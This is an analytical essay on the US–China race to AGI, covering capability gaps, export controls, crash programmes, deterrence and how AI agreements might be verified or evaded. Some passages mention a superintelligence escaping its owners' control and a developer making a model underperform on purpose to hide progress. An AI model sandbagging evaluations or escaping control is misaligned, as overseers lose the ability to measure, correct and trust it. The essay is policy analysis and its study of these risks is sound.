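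Other measures of the gap between the best American and Chinese models give different results. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). But in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed scores of 65 for the best public American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on another index, and warned that the lag could reach nine months.

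Percentages like these depend heavily on the test. When leading models already answer most questions correctly, a better model can gain only a few points, even if it reflects several months of progress. A gap in months is more useful for a model of the race, because the other quantities are also in months. But it covers only public models and doesn't show how long either country needs to reach AGI.

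The gap in compute is larger. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute and will combine it in one national effort. It expects the largest two or three American companies to have 15 to 20 per cent each by the end of 2027. On those figures, China's combined compute would still be less than that of one leading American company. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 estimate of smuggled chips whose upper bound is more than five times its lower bound.

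Other Chinese advantages would not quickly make up for a shortage of chips. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn it into useful compute. DeepSeek, one of its best-known developers, had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The Chinese government could probably make companies merge faster than the American government could, which would give China a smaller s, but the merged programme would have fewer resources. If the United States were behind, it would probably have plenty of chips but be slow to settle who should control them.

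### Export controls and the rival's remaining time

A state can also try to lengthen T by slowing its rival. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. If such controls cut a rival's pace by a quarter, a rival 8 months away would need almost 11 months. The crash programme that finishes in month 9 would then win instead of losing.

Controls on chip sales work slowly because the rival keeps the chips it already has, but controls on rented chips can take effect sooner. Chinese developers have been renting American chips in foreign data centres, and a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard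 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Chinese companies reported delays almost at once. According to Reuters reporting summarised in GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), Z.AI may postpone its next main model from late 2026 to 2027. Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its foreign data centres. If its research slowed in proportion, which is far from certain, its remaining time to AGI would roughly double. But Reuters also blamed better American defences against distillation, so the rule explains only part of the delay.

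Moonshot is already looking for data centres in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's progress raises doubts about how useful the restrictions are, since its researchers have become good at adapting models to domestic hardware. This objection is serious over several years but matters less over several months, because chip factories take about two years to expand. The more immediate problem is that a programme near maturity may already own the chips it needs to finish, in which case a new control would hardly change T.

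China has no comparable hold over American chips. It could restrict exports of critical raw materials, but factories keep stocks, and a shortage would affect chips made in later years more than a training run already under way.

### Starting early

Supporters of an early start can make a strong case from arithmetic alone. The table shows how much faster a state would have to work to catch a rival seven months ahead, which is the average American lead over China.

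| Rival's remaining time | Speed-up needed if organising takes 6 months | Speed-up needed if organising takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 4.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | Impossible | 3.3 times |

If it started three years ahead, the state could tolerate six months of confusion and only a modest improvement. It would also have time to build data centres and power stations, which would be no use to a late programme, and to protect its weights before anyone stole them. The safety pause that Aschenbrenner wants would be easier too, since without a state programme competing companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down. An early start would also leave room for official delays like those before the Manhattan Project. A British study concluded in March 1941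 that an atomic bomb was inevitable, and the American committee responsible ignored it for months.

The rival can make the same calculation and start its own crash programme. Suppose a state is 12 months from AGI and its rival is 10 months away, and both start crash programmes that take six months to organise and then double the pace of work. The rival finishes in month 8 and the state in month 9. The rival still finishes first, and both have two or three fewer months to test their systems or negotiate. The state gains by starting only if the rival fails to notice, cannot respond or was going to start a crash programme anyway. The Chinese government has not pooled its companies' compute, and an American crash programme might persuade it to.

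It is also unclear when a state that started early would feel able to stop. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She found that, in practice, they treated a larger lead as always better. A government that thinks this way will see a case for speeding up whether its lead is three months or three years.

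Some preparations would shorten the organising time, s, without starting a race. A government could draft its emergency orders, agree in advance how it would pay companies for their chips, vet willing researchers and help laboratories guard their weights. If this cut s from six months to three, the speed-up needed against a rival 8 months away would fall from 4.5 to 2.4. The United States has most reason to start by guarding the weights, since its companies are ahead and have the most to lose from theft. China would gain more from planning how to pool its chips, but the plan would work only if companies knew about it, and American intelligence might well hear of it and conclude that a Chinese crash programme had begun.

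## How much is lost by finishing second?

A state that reaches AGI seven months after its rival might lose its independence, or it might lose some export markets and catch up the following year. Attack and extreme haste are both dangerous, so they make sense only if the second state to reach AGI loses something it can never recover. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

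### How a lead of months could become decisive

An AGI could do the work of AI researchers, and its owner could run many copies of it. Each improvement would make the copies better researchers, so the next would come sooner. A runaway version of this process is called an intelligence explosion. The leader could then put its much better AI to work on weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask readers to imagine the Allies in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers instead of one. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find a rival's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A state that could do this would have a decisive strategic advantage.

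Suppose the leader reaches AGI seven months before its rival, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time the rival has AGI, the leader has done work that would have taken 70 months at the old pace, so it is almost six years ahead. But the rival's research then speeds up too, and if it has as many chips as the leader, it can do the same work in another seven months. The leader has a large advantage at any given moment, but the rival can still reach the same level later unless the leader uses that advantage to stop it.

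### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

(growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort) × (gain in research effort per point of ability) × 6.5 > 1.

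Efficiency here means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so the first ratio is about 1. Models gain about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index when efficiency rises 2.7-fold, so each point takes an efficiency gain of roughly 15 per cent. Because ideas get harder to find, developers need about 15 per cent more research effort after each one-point gain to keep up the same pace. AI can sustain the acceleration on its own only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

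The economists roughly estimate that productivity rises by 9 per cent with each point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even four times is very likely an overestimate.

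The feedback is probably getting stronger, though, and an average over 16 points could understate the figure for the most recent ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

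Even a real acceleration might not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help to pick apples, and notes that many observers think the agents take only the low-hanging fruit. A test by METR supports this view. Programmers had made 82 improvements that together made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions.

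Limited compute could also slow the leader. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments, and AIs doing research would need to run experiments too. Some better algorithms also work well only in very large training runs, so the leader might have to wait for new data centres before using them. The acceleration might also be largely confined to software, mathematics and other work that a computer can easily check, which would improve the leader's weapons less.

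A leader that pulls ahead may still need a large lead to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine a scale of AI ability on which level 30 would dominate level 15 but no single step would be decisive. A follower could stay within a few levels by copying methods or stealing weights. A lead of several months could plausibly grow into one of several years, but this is unproven. The economists' estimate is evidence that this widening has not begun, but weak evidence about what will happen once a developer has AGI.

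### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A state with a large lead in AI would still have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons. In an essay for Perry World House, James Fearon argues that overcoming them would take either a first strike that reliably destroyed the rival's whole arsenal or an almost perfect defence against it. He thinks both are unlikely.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If just 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be about 37 per cent. The rival could lower that chance further with decoys. Cyberattacks might disable the systems that transmit launch orders, but only temporarily, and the rival could disconnect those systems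 from outside networks.

A defence would have to stop more than missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. He accepts that an AGI capable of controlling the minds of enemy leaders would defeat all these countermeasures. But he argues that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it and there is little left to discuss.

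The argument is convincing for a state that has time to prepare. It is less convincing if the leader gains several years of military research in a few months, because the second state could disconnect computers quickly but would need years to build submarines. The leader would face similar delays with its new weapons, since it would have to manufacture billions of drones before using them. Much would therefore depend on how well the second state had protected its arsenal before its rival reached AGI.

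Some ways of preserving deterrence could endanger both sides. Goldstein and Salib warn that a frightened government might let more officers launch nuclear weapons, or build a "dead hand" system that would launch them automatically unless someone kept cancelling the order. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, so even a state that finished first could end up less safe than before.

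### What the second state would lose

If nuclear deterrence holds, the state that finishes second keeps its territory. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which strength matters most, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. On this view, even a state that AGI had made vastly richer could not conquer a nuclear rival.

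Losses abroad could still be severe. Goldstein and Salib think a United States without AGI could no longer police the globe, because it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Similarly, if the United States had AGI first, China could deter an invasion but might have to give up its ambitions in Taiwan, where the side with better conventional forces might win.

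The first state would also have to turn its AGI into military strength and wealth, as CNAS stresses. A design for a drone swarm is of no military use without factories to build it, and the army must then learn to fight with the drones. Both tasks involve thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Karl Mueller of RAND, also writing for Perry World House, assumes it would take more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into economies and armed forces. He suggests China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to make better use of the technology. A state with strong manufacturing could field AGI-designed weapons before its rival even if the rival developed AGI first.

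The cost of finishing second thus depends on both the leader's research and the survival of deterrence.

| | Nuclear deterrence holds | Nuclear deterrence fails |
|---|---|---|
| The lead stays small | The second state loses some influence and then catches up | Each side may soon be able to disarm the other, so both fear a first strike |
| The lead grows to several years' work | The second state keeps its territory but may lose allies, markets and wars abroad | The second state may lose its independence |

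Only the bottom right-hand outcome fully supports the case for racing almost regardless of the consequences. That outcome cannot be ruled out, but it requires both a strong acceleration and a failure of deterrence before the second state can respond.

### The Manhattan Trap

If superintelligence would be decisive, though, a race to build it would be disastrous for the states in it, Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The case for racing assumes that governments understand how decisive superintelligence would be and put their own survival first. But a rival government that did both might prefer a limited attack, with some risk of nuclear war, to certain subordination.

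The leader could try to protect its project with secrecy. If spies still get in, the rival can steal the research and keep up, so the leader gains little by racing. But if the secrecy works, the rival may feel that it has to attack. Moving the work to a few secure sites would also make the project easier to bomb.

Katzke and Futerman think a race would avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would not need to race either. The leader might hide how close it was to superintelligence, which they consider unlikely for so large a project. Or the rival might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it didn't need to attack. That would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

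The winner would still be in danger, because a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely such an escape is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. To get far ahead before anyone could respond, a system would have to improve extremely fast, leaving its developers little time to check whether their controls still worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also accepts that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of losing control. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

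Supporters of fast development reply that slowing AI down would also slow safety work, because researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have only half as long with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when a system fails them. This is a strong objection to racing at the very end, when a developer most needs to be able to stop.

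Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would be better off if they all held back. They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets the following payoffs.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, because each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

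The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would not race. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A RAND study found that the race to AGI could take that form. A government that is confident of controlling its own system and afraid of its rival's may well see the game this way. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. A government concerned only with national survival would then go ahead.

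Perhaps the best reply to the Manhattan Trap is that racing and attacking require different degrees of certainty. A government might speed up its programme because it saw a one in five chance that superintelligence would be decisive. Its rival could see the same chance and still not attack, because an attack would bring an immediate risk of war while the threat might never materialise. The rival would only have to expect to survive losing the race, not to win it as the third condition requires. But this reply gets weaker as the leader nears success, because new evidence could convince the rival that superintelligence would be decisive, which would strengthen the case for attacking as well as the case for racing.

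### Preparing to be second

A government can also reduce what it would lose by finishing second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a mix of resilience and countermeasures modelled on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It is meant to reduce what an attack on the AI industry could achieve, and to avoid disaster whichever path AI takes. Fearon's essay suggests measures that would serve this purpose, such as backup communications, stricter isolation of nuclear command systems and missile launchers that are harder to find. China could adopt similar measures if it feared an American lead.

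Rideout assumes that AGI will change the military balance slowly enough for countermeasures to keep up, or that a state can prepare most of them in advance. It would work well if the first AGI took years to affect armed forces, but would protect much less against a superintelligence that invented and built new weapons in months. Many of its measures would still be useful if AGI came late or mattered less than people expect, unlike an attack on a rival's data centres.

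If a state copied or stole the leader's AGI, as CNAS wants Washington to be ready to do, how fast it did so would matter more than how fast its army moved. If the leader's research had become ten times faster, weights stolen a month earlier would be behind by what used to be ten months of progress. If progress were steadier, the thief would be only a month behind. The thief would also copy the system's flaws, so a theft could spread an AI that its developers were already struggling to control.

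Stealing a rival's model is probably feasible at present. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and a few months of improvements would be very unlikely to take them to level 4. A government could prepare by recruiting spies and engineers and reserving chips for the stolen model, but a rival that noticed might protect its weights better or hide its progress.

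### What would the winner do with its lead?

Gwern asks what a winner would do in the year or two before others caught up, a question that copying and theft make more pressing. He thinks planning to ask the AGI is not a serious answer if the government would refuse to carry out every plan that would work. He gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured bombing Moscow before the Soviet Union could build up its own arsenal. That might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. If an AGI proposed disabling China's data centres by force, an American president might also refuse, and the lead would then run out.

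A rival cannot count on such restraint. Goldstein and Salib note that a state with AGI might be tempted to attack before others had it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry. A leading state that did not intend to use force would have to convince its rival of this before reaching AGI, when it might not yet have decided what to do with its lead.

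## How could a rival's progress, or its restraint, be checked?

A government needs to know how close its rival is to AGI before it can choose a response. If the two states later agree to stop, each will need to know that the other has stopped. A government can use spies, satellites and analysts to estimate a rival's progress without its consent. Verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, usually requires the rival's help, because the forbidden work would take place inside computers.

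### What an outsider can see

A programme has to get chips before it can train anything, so chip purchases give early warning that it is growing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A list of purchases roughly indicates how large a model the rival could train. It doesn't show what the chips are for, since a company that wants to serve more customers also buys more chips. It also leaves out chips that the rival smuggles in or rents abroad, and a programme near maturity may have bought all it needs the year before.

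Running chips use electricity and give off heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A data centre of that size needs a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI has catalogued 96 AI data centres with an estimated combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group as saying that a site's real cooling capacity could be double or half its estimate.

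*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the pattern of chips' power use may reveal whether they are training a model or running a finished one. The pattern would not show how good the model was.

A published model is better evidence of ability, because anyone can test it, but it shows only the least that the rival can do.

If leading researchers stop publishing or move to a guarded site, the rival is probably organising a more serious effort. Such changes are hard to hide when a project involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. Staff movements show how much a government or company cares about a project, but they are weak evidence of whether the research is working.

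Intercepted plans and messages can reveal much more, including how close the rival's own researchers think they are, but they are easy to misread. Project leaders may promise their superiors early success, and a government that expects eavesdroppers can plant false documents. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that a state cannot rely on this access because the rival may improve its security. An agency that learns something important may be unable to share it without exposing its source.

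### Why the most important evidence is hidden

Outsiders can examine almost nothing about an unreleased model. Its developer can test it on a small share of the chips used to train it, and the data centre might look much the same from above the day before the rival reached AGI and the day after.

Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because they may exist only in researchers' heads and a few pages of code. They also make old evidence misleading. At the recent pace of improvement, a rival could in effect triple its computing power in a year without adding a chip, and an agency that counted every chip correctly would see no change.

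Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that states can probably see much of one another's AI projects for now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects American companies' security to be too weak to stop China from following their technical work. He thinks a sudden jump in ability would be surprising, because AI has progressed steadily, but accepts that one could catch China unawares. Chinese officials might also misjudge their spies' reports if they shared the doubts about language models that seem more common in China than in the United States.

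Stealing a rival's secret model would not settle how capable it is either, because developers struggle to measure even their own models. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the longest tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. In May 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its current tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It might therefore be hard to tell a model that could complete 20-hour tasks from one that could complete 200-hour tasks. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and time people doing them while the models keep improving.

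A poor result can also mislead, since a developer could hide its progress by making a model perform badly on purpose. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to prove it lacks one. Barnett and Scher's list of open research questions includes measuring the American lead over other countries.

### How much a warning sign should change an estimate

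Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is near maturity. Its intelligence agency then reports a warning sign, such as the transfer of the rival's best researchers to a guarded site. The sign would appear in 80 per cent of cases where the rival was near maturity. It would also appear in 20 per cent of cases where the rival was not, perhaps because the rival had become more worried about spies.

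In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be near maturity in 100. The sign would appear in 80 of those and in 180 of the other 900, so only 80 of the 260 warnings would be correct. The sign therefore raises the probability that the rival is near maturity from 10 per cent to 31 per cent, and a government that treated it as proof would be wrong more than two times in three.

The result changes a great deal with the starting estimate and the quality of the evidence.

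| Starting estimate | Evidence | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | One sign, as in the example | 31% |
| 10% | Two independent signs of the same quality | 64% |
| 10% | Three independent signs of the same quality | 88% |
| 10% | One sign that appears in only 5% of false cases | 64% |
| 50% | One sign, as in the example | 80% |

Signs are often not independent. A single decision to tighten security might lead researchers both to move to a guarded site and to stop publishing, and the two signs together would then mean little more than either one alone. The last row shows the danger of judging such signs when a government is already frightened. Officials who already see an even chance that the rival is near maturity will be fairly sure of it after one ambiguous report, much as some American officials were sure of a German bomb.

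False alarms also build up over time. If an agency looked for a sign of this quality every month, with an independent 20 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The absence of the sign is more informative, at least on paper, because it lowers the probability from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent. But a rival that knows what the agency is looking for can avoid giving the sign by leaving its researchers where they are.

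Nobody knows the true percentages for any sign, since analysts have no past cases of a state approaching AGI. The calculation is still useful because an agency doing it must state how often it would expect the same sign if the rival were not close. Evidence that would be common whether or not the rival was close should hardly change the estimate, however alarming it sounds.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

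A state that has agreed to stop must prove that something is not happening. It can open a data centre to inspectors, but it can't show them that no other data centre exists. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking chips, because their number is limited. The more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer are left for a secret project.

Satellites and spies alone cannot verify a rival's progress towards AGI or its restraint. The superpowers checked their nuclear arms agreements from a distance until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but a missile has only one use, whereas a chip can run almost any program. Finding a chip therefore does not reveal whether its owner is using it within the rules.

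How hard it is to check a rival's restraint depends on what the states have promised. If they have promised to switch everything off, inspectors at a known site can cut the power and make sure it stays off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort. A promise to stop training new models while continuing to serve customers is much harder to check, because the same chips can do both jobs and inspectors have to find out what they are computing.

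Checking a rival's progress or its restraint would probably begin with a registry of AI chips. Owners would declare how many chips they had and where, and inspectors would visit the declared data centres to count them. Cameras could show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Inspectors could also look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do when they compare a plant with its plans.

New chips are fairly easy to add to a registry because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre, and states could halt production if the tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. Finding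 the millions of chips that companies already own is harder.

Inspectors could use security features inside registered chips to check what the chips are doing. A chip could sign an electronic record of the code and data that had produced a model, and inspectors could compare the record with what the developer had declared. This would give them the clearest view of the work. Harack and colleagues think features already present in some leading chips might allow these checks to start quickly, but Baker and colleagues doubt that those features would withstand attacks by a determined state. They mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security component with a laptop in 2020. Replacing four million H100 chips with more secure ones, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

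Separate devices could instead monitor the chips from outside. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would record their power use. Inspectors could repeat random parts of a declared training run on computers they trusted and see whether the results matched. They could also check whether the declared work accounted for all the power used. These devices would work with existing chips, but their measurements would be less exact. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the work done by a million chips, the other 5 per cent would equal the full output of 50,000 chips.

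Inspectors could also meet staff regularly in private, with rewards for those who report violations, as Baker and colleagues propose. This needs no new technology and could expose attempts to tamper with the chips or sensors. It might fail against a small, loyal group under close surveillance. It could also become less effective if AI did most of the research, because fewer people would know about a secret project, although data centres would probably still need builders and maintenance staff.

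Baker and colleagues list six layers of checks: chip features, network taps, power sensors, whistle-blowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle detect a violation without the others, so a cheat would have to get past all of them. But to do this, each layer has to cover every route to a violation, and even a perfect record of activity on declared chips would not reveal secret work on undeclared ones.

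### How long verification would take to set up

States could use some of these methods almost at once, but would have to develop others for years.

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Regular images of large sites | Permission to visit suspicious buildings | Available now |
| Inspections and cameras | Experience from nuclear inspections | Access to data centres and trained inspectors | Could start once states agreed on access |
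| Spies, whistle-blowers and interviews | Established methods | Protected ways for staff to meet inspectors | Less than a year |
| Network taps and power sensors | Designs and some suitable technology | Perhaps millions of trusted devices, and reliable ways to interpret their data | Several months at best |
| New security features in chips | Weaker features in some current chips | Better designs, and enough new chips to matter | Several years |

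The estimate of less than a year comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the last two come from Harack and colleagues. Their "several months" for separate devices looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues say that the strongest network taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips, and that small margins of error might require a device for every chip. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had not hidden anything in the devices.

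Harack and colleagues are more cautious overall. They say states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They also say the work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checking was possible. If a rival is six months from AGI, a promise to limit only certain kinds of training would therefore be very hard to verify. The two states would have to rely on counting chips, cutting power and questioning staff, which suit a complete shutdown better than detailed rules.

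The checks must also work quickly once the agreement begins. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines an early warning as one that comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Monthly inspections could probably catch a 100-day training run, but they might miss one that had only three weeks left when the rival promised to stop.

### How much could a state hide?

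Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the world's chips to the buildings that held them.

These numbers probably overstate how much a state could hide. Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, and many of the untraced chips belong to smaller companies with nothing to conceal. Governments with sales records, spies and compulsory declarations should find many more of the chips. But inspectors would have to be extremely thorough, because missing even 0.5% of the world's chips would leave about 100,000 hidden, six times as many as Meta used to train the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024.

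A single building with that many chips would be hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres of that size worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But Epoch AI has warned that its own searches can miss obscure sites of less than 100 megawatts. Searchers usually need a clue, such as a rumour or a permit, to know which building to examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats satellite images as one method among several.

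A state could hide its chips underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Instruments that detect underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data centre from other structures. A state could also avoid using the electricity grid by installing a reactor like those on large warships. Some of these reactors can supply more than 100 megawatts.

Underwater sites look less practical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalent chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours, and technicians could not open a sealed capsule on the seabed to make repairs. The state would need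 a lot of spare equipment and have to accept long delays.

Satellites would be unlikely to detect heat from the running capsules except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to spot because it would involve large shipyards and cable-laying vessels, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised building on land.

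A state could also spread its chips among thousands of small sites connected by the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to AI development, has proposed that owners register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cheat could stay below that limit at each site and train one model across all of them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes limiting memory as well. According to its simulations, this would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks some of them would reveal the scheme.

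MIRI concludes that a state would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. This is plausible for a frontier model trained from scratch, although the simulations extrapolate from experiments to a scale nobody has tried. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about the future, because a dangerous model will need fewer chips as algorithms improve, and small sites are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They expect searches for hidden chips to fail before monitoring of known chips does.

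The problem is worse if the rival is already close to AGI when it agrees to stop. It would still have its unfinished model and would need only enough hidden chips to finish training it, which might be far fewer than it had already used. A chip registry would not show whether it had copied the model's weights.

### Secrets and targets

A state may reject inspections even if it intends to keep its promises. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Harack and colleagues cite, describe a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal the other's secrets or military targets. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system, in part because inspectors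 might learn civilian laboratories' trade secrets.

AI makes this trade-off easier in one respect, because a computer can check information without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues describe a possible scheme in which a developer's equipment produces a short code from the data and software as a model is trained. The code reveals nothing about them, but anyone who later has the originals can confirm that they match it. The developer takes the originals to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected and guard together. Computers there compare them with the code, test whether the training broke the rules and report only the result.

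Baker and colleagues likewise suggest limiting the output to something as small as "pass" or "fail". A well-designed program could therefore reveal less than an inspector at a missile base, who can't help seeing other equipment. Nobody has yet built a neutral data centre of this kind, and both governments would have to believe it was secure against the best hackers in the world.

Large commercial data centres are also hard to hide. If a rival has already found them in satellite images, an inspection reveals little more about where they are. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack.

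But a mistake during inspections could harm an AI developer much more than a missile base, because a rival could use stolen model weights without building a factory, which it would need to make use of a stolen missile design. Monitoring devices could also give spies access to the developer's systems, or let a rival sabotage the chips being monitored. A state that was ahead would therefore have more to lose from inspections than one that was behind.

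Military AI raises a further problem, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same kinds of chips as companies and won't want a rival to know where all of them are. If inspectors exempt military chips, a government can hide a forbidden project among them, but including them in the registry gives the rival a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing chips in monitored containers that can report what the chips are doing without revealing exactly where they are, but this too needs more research. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment.

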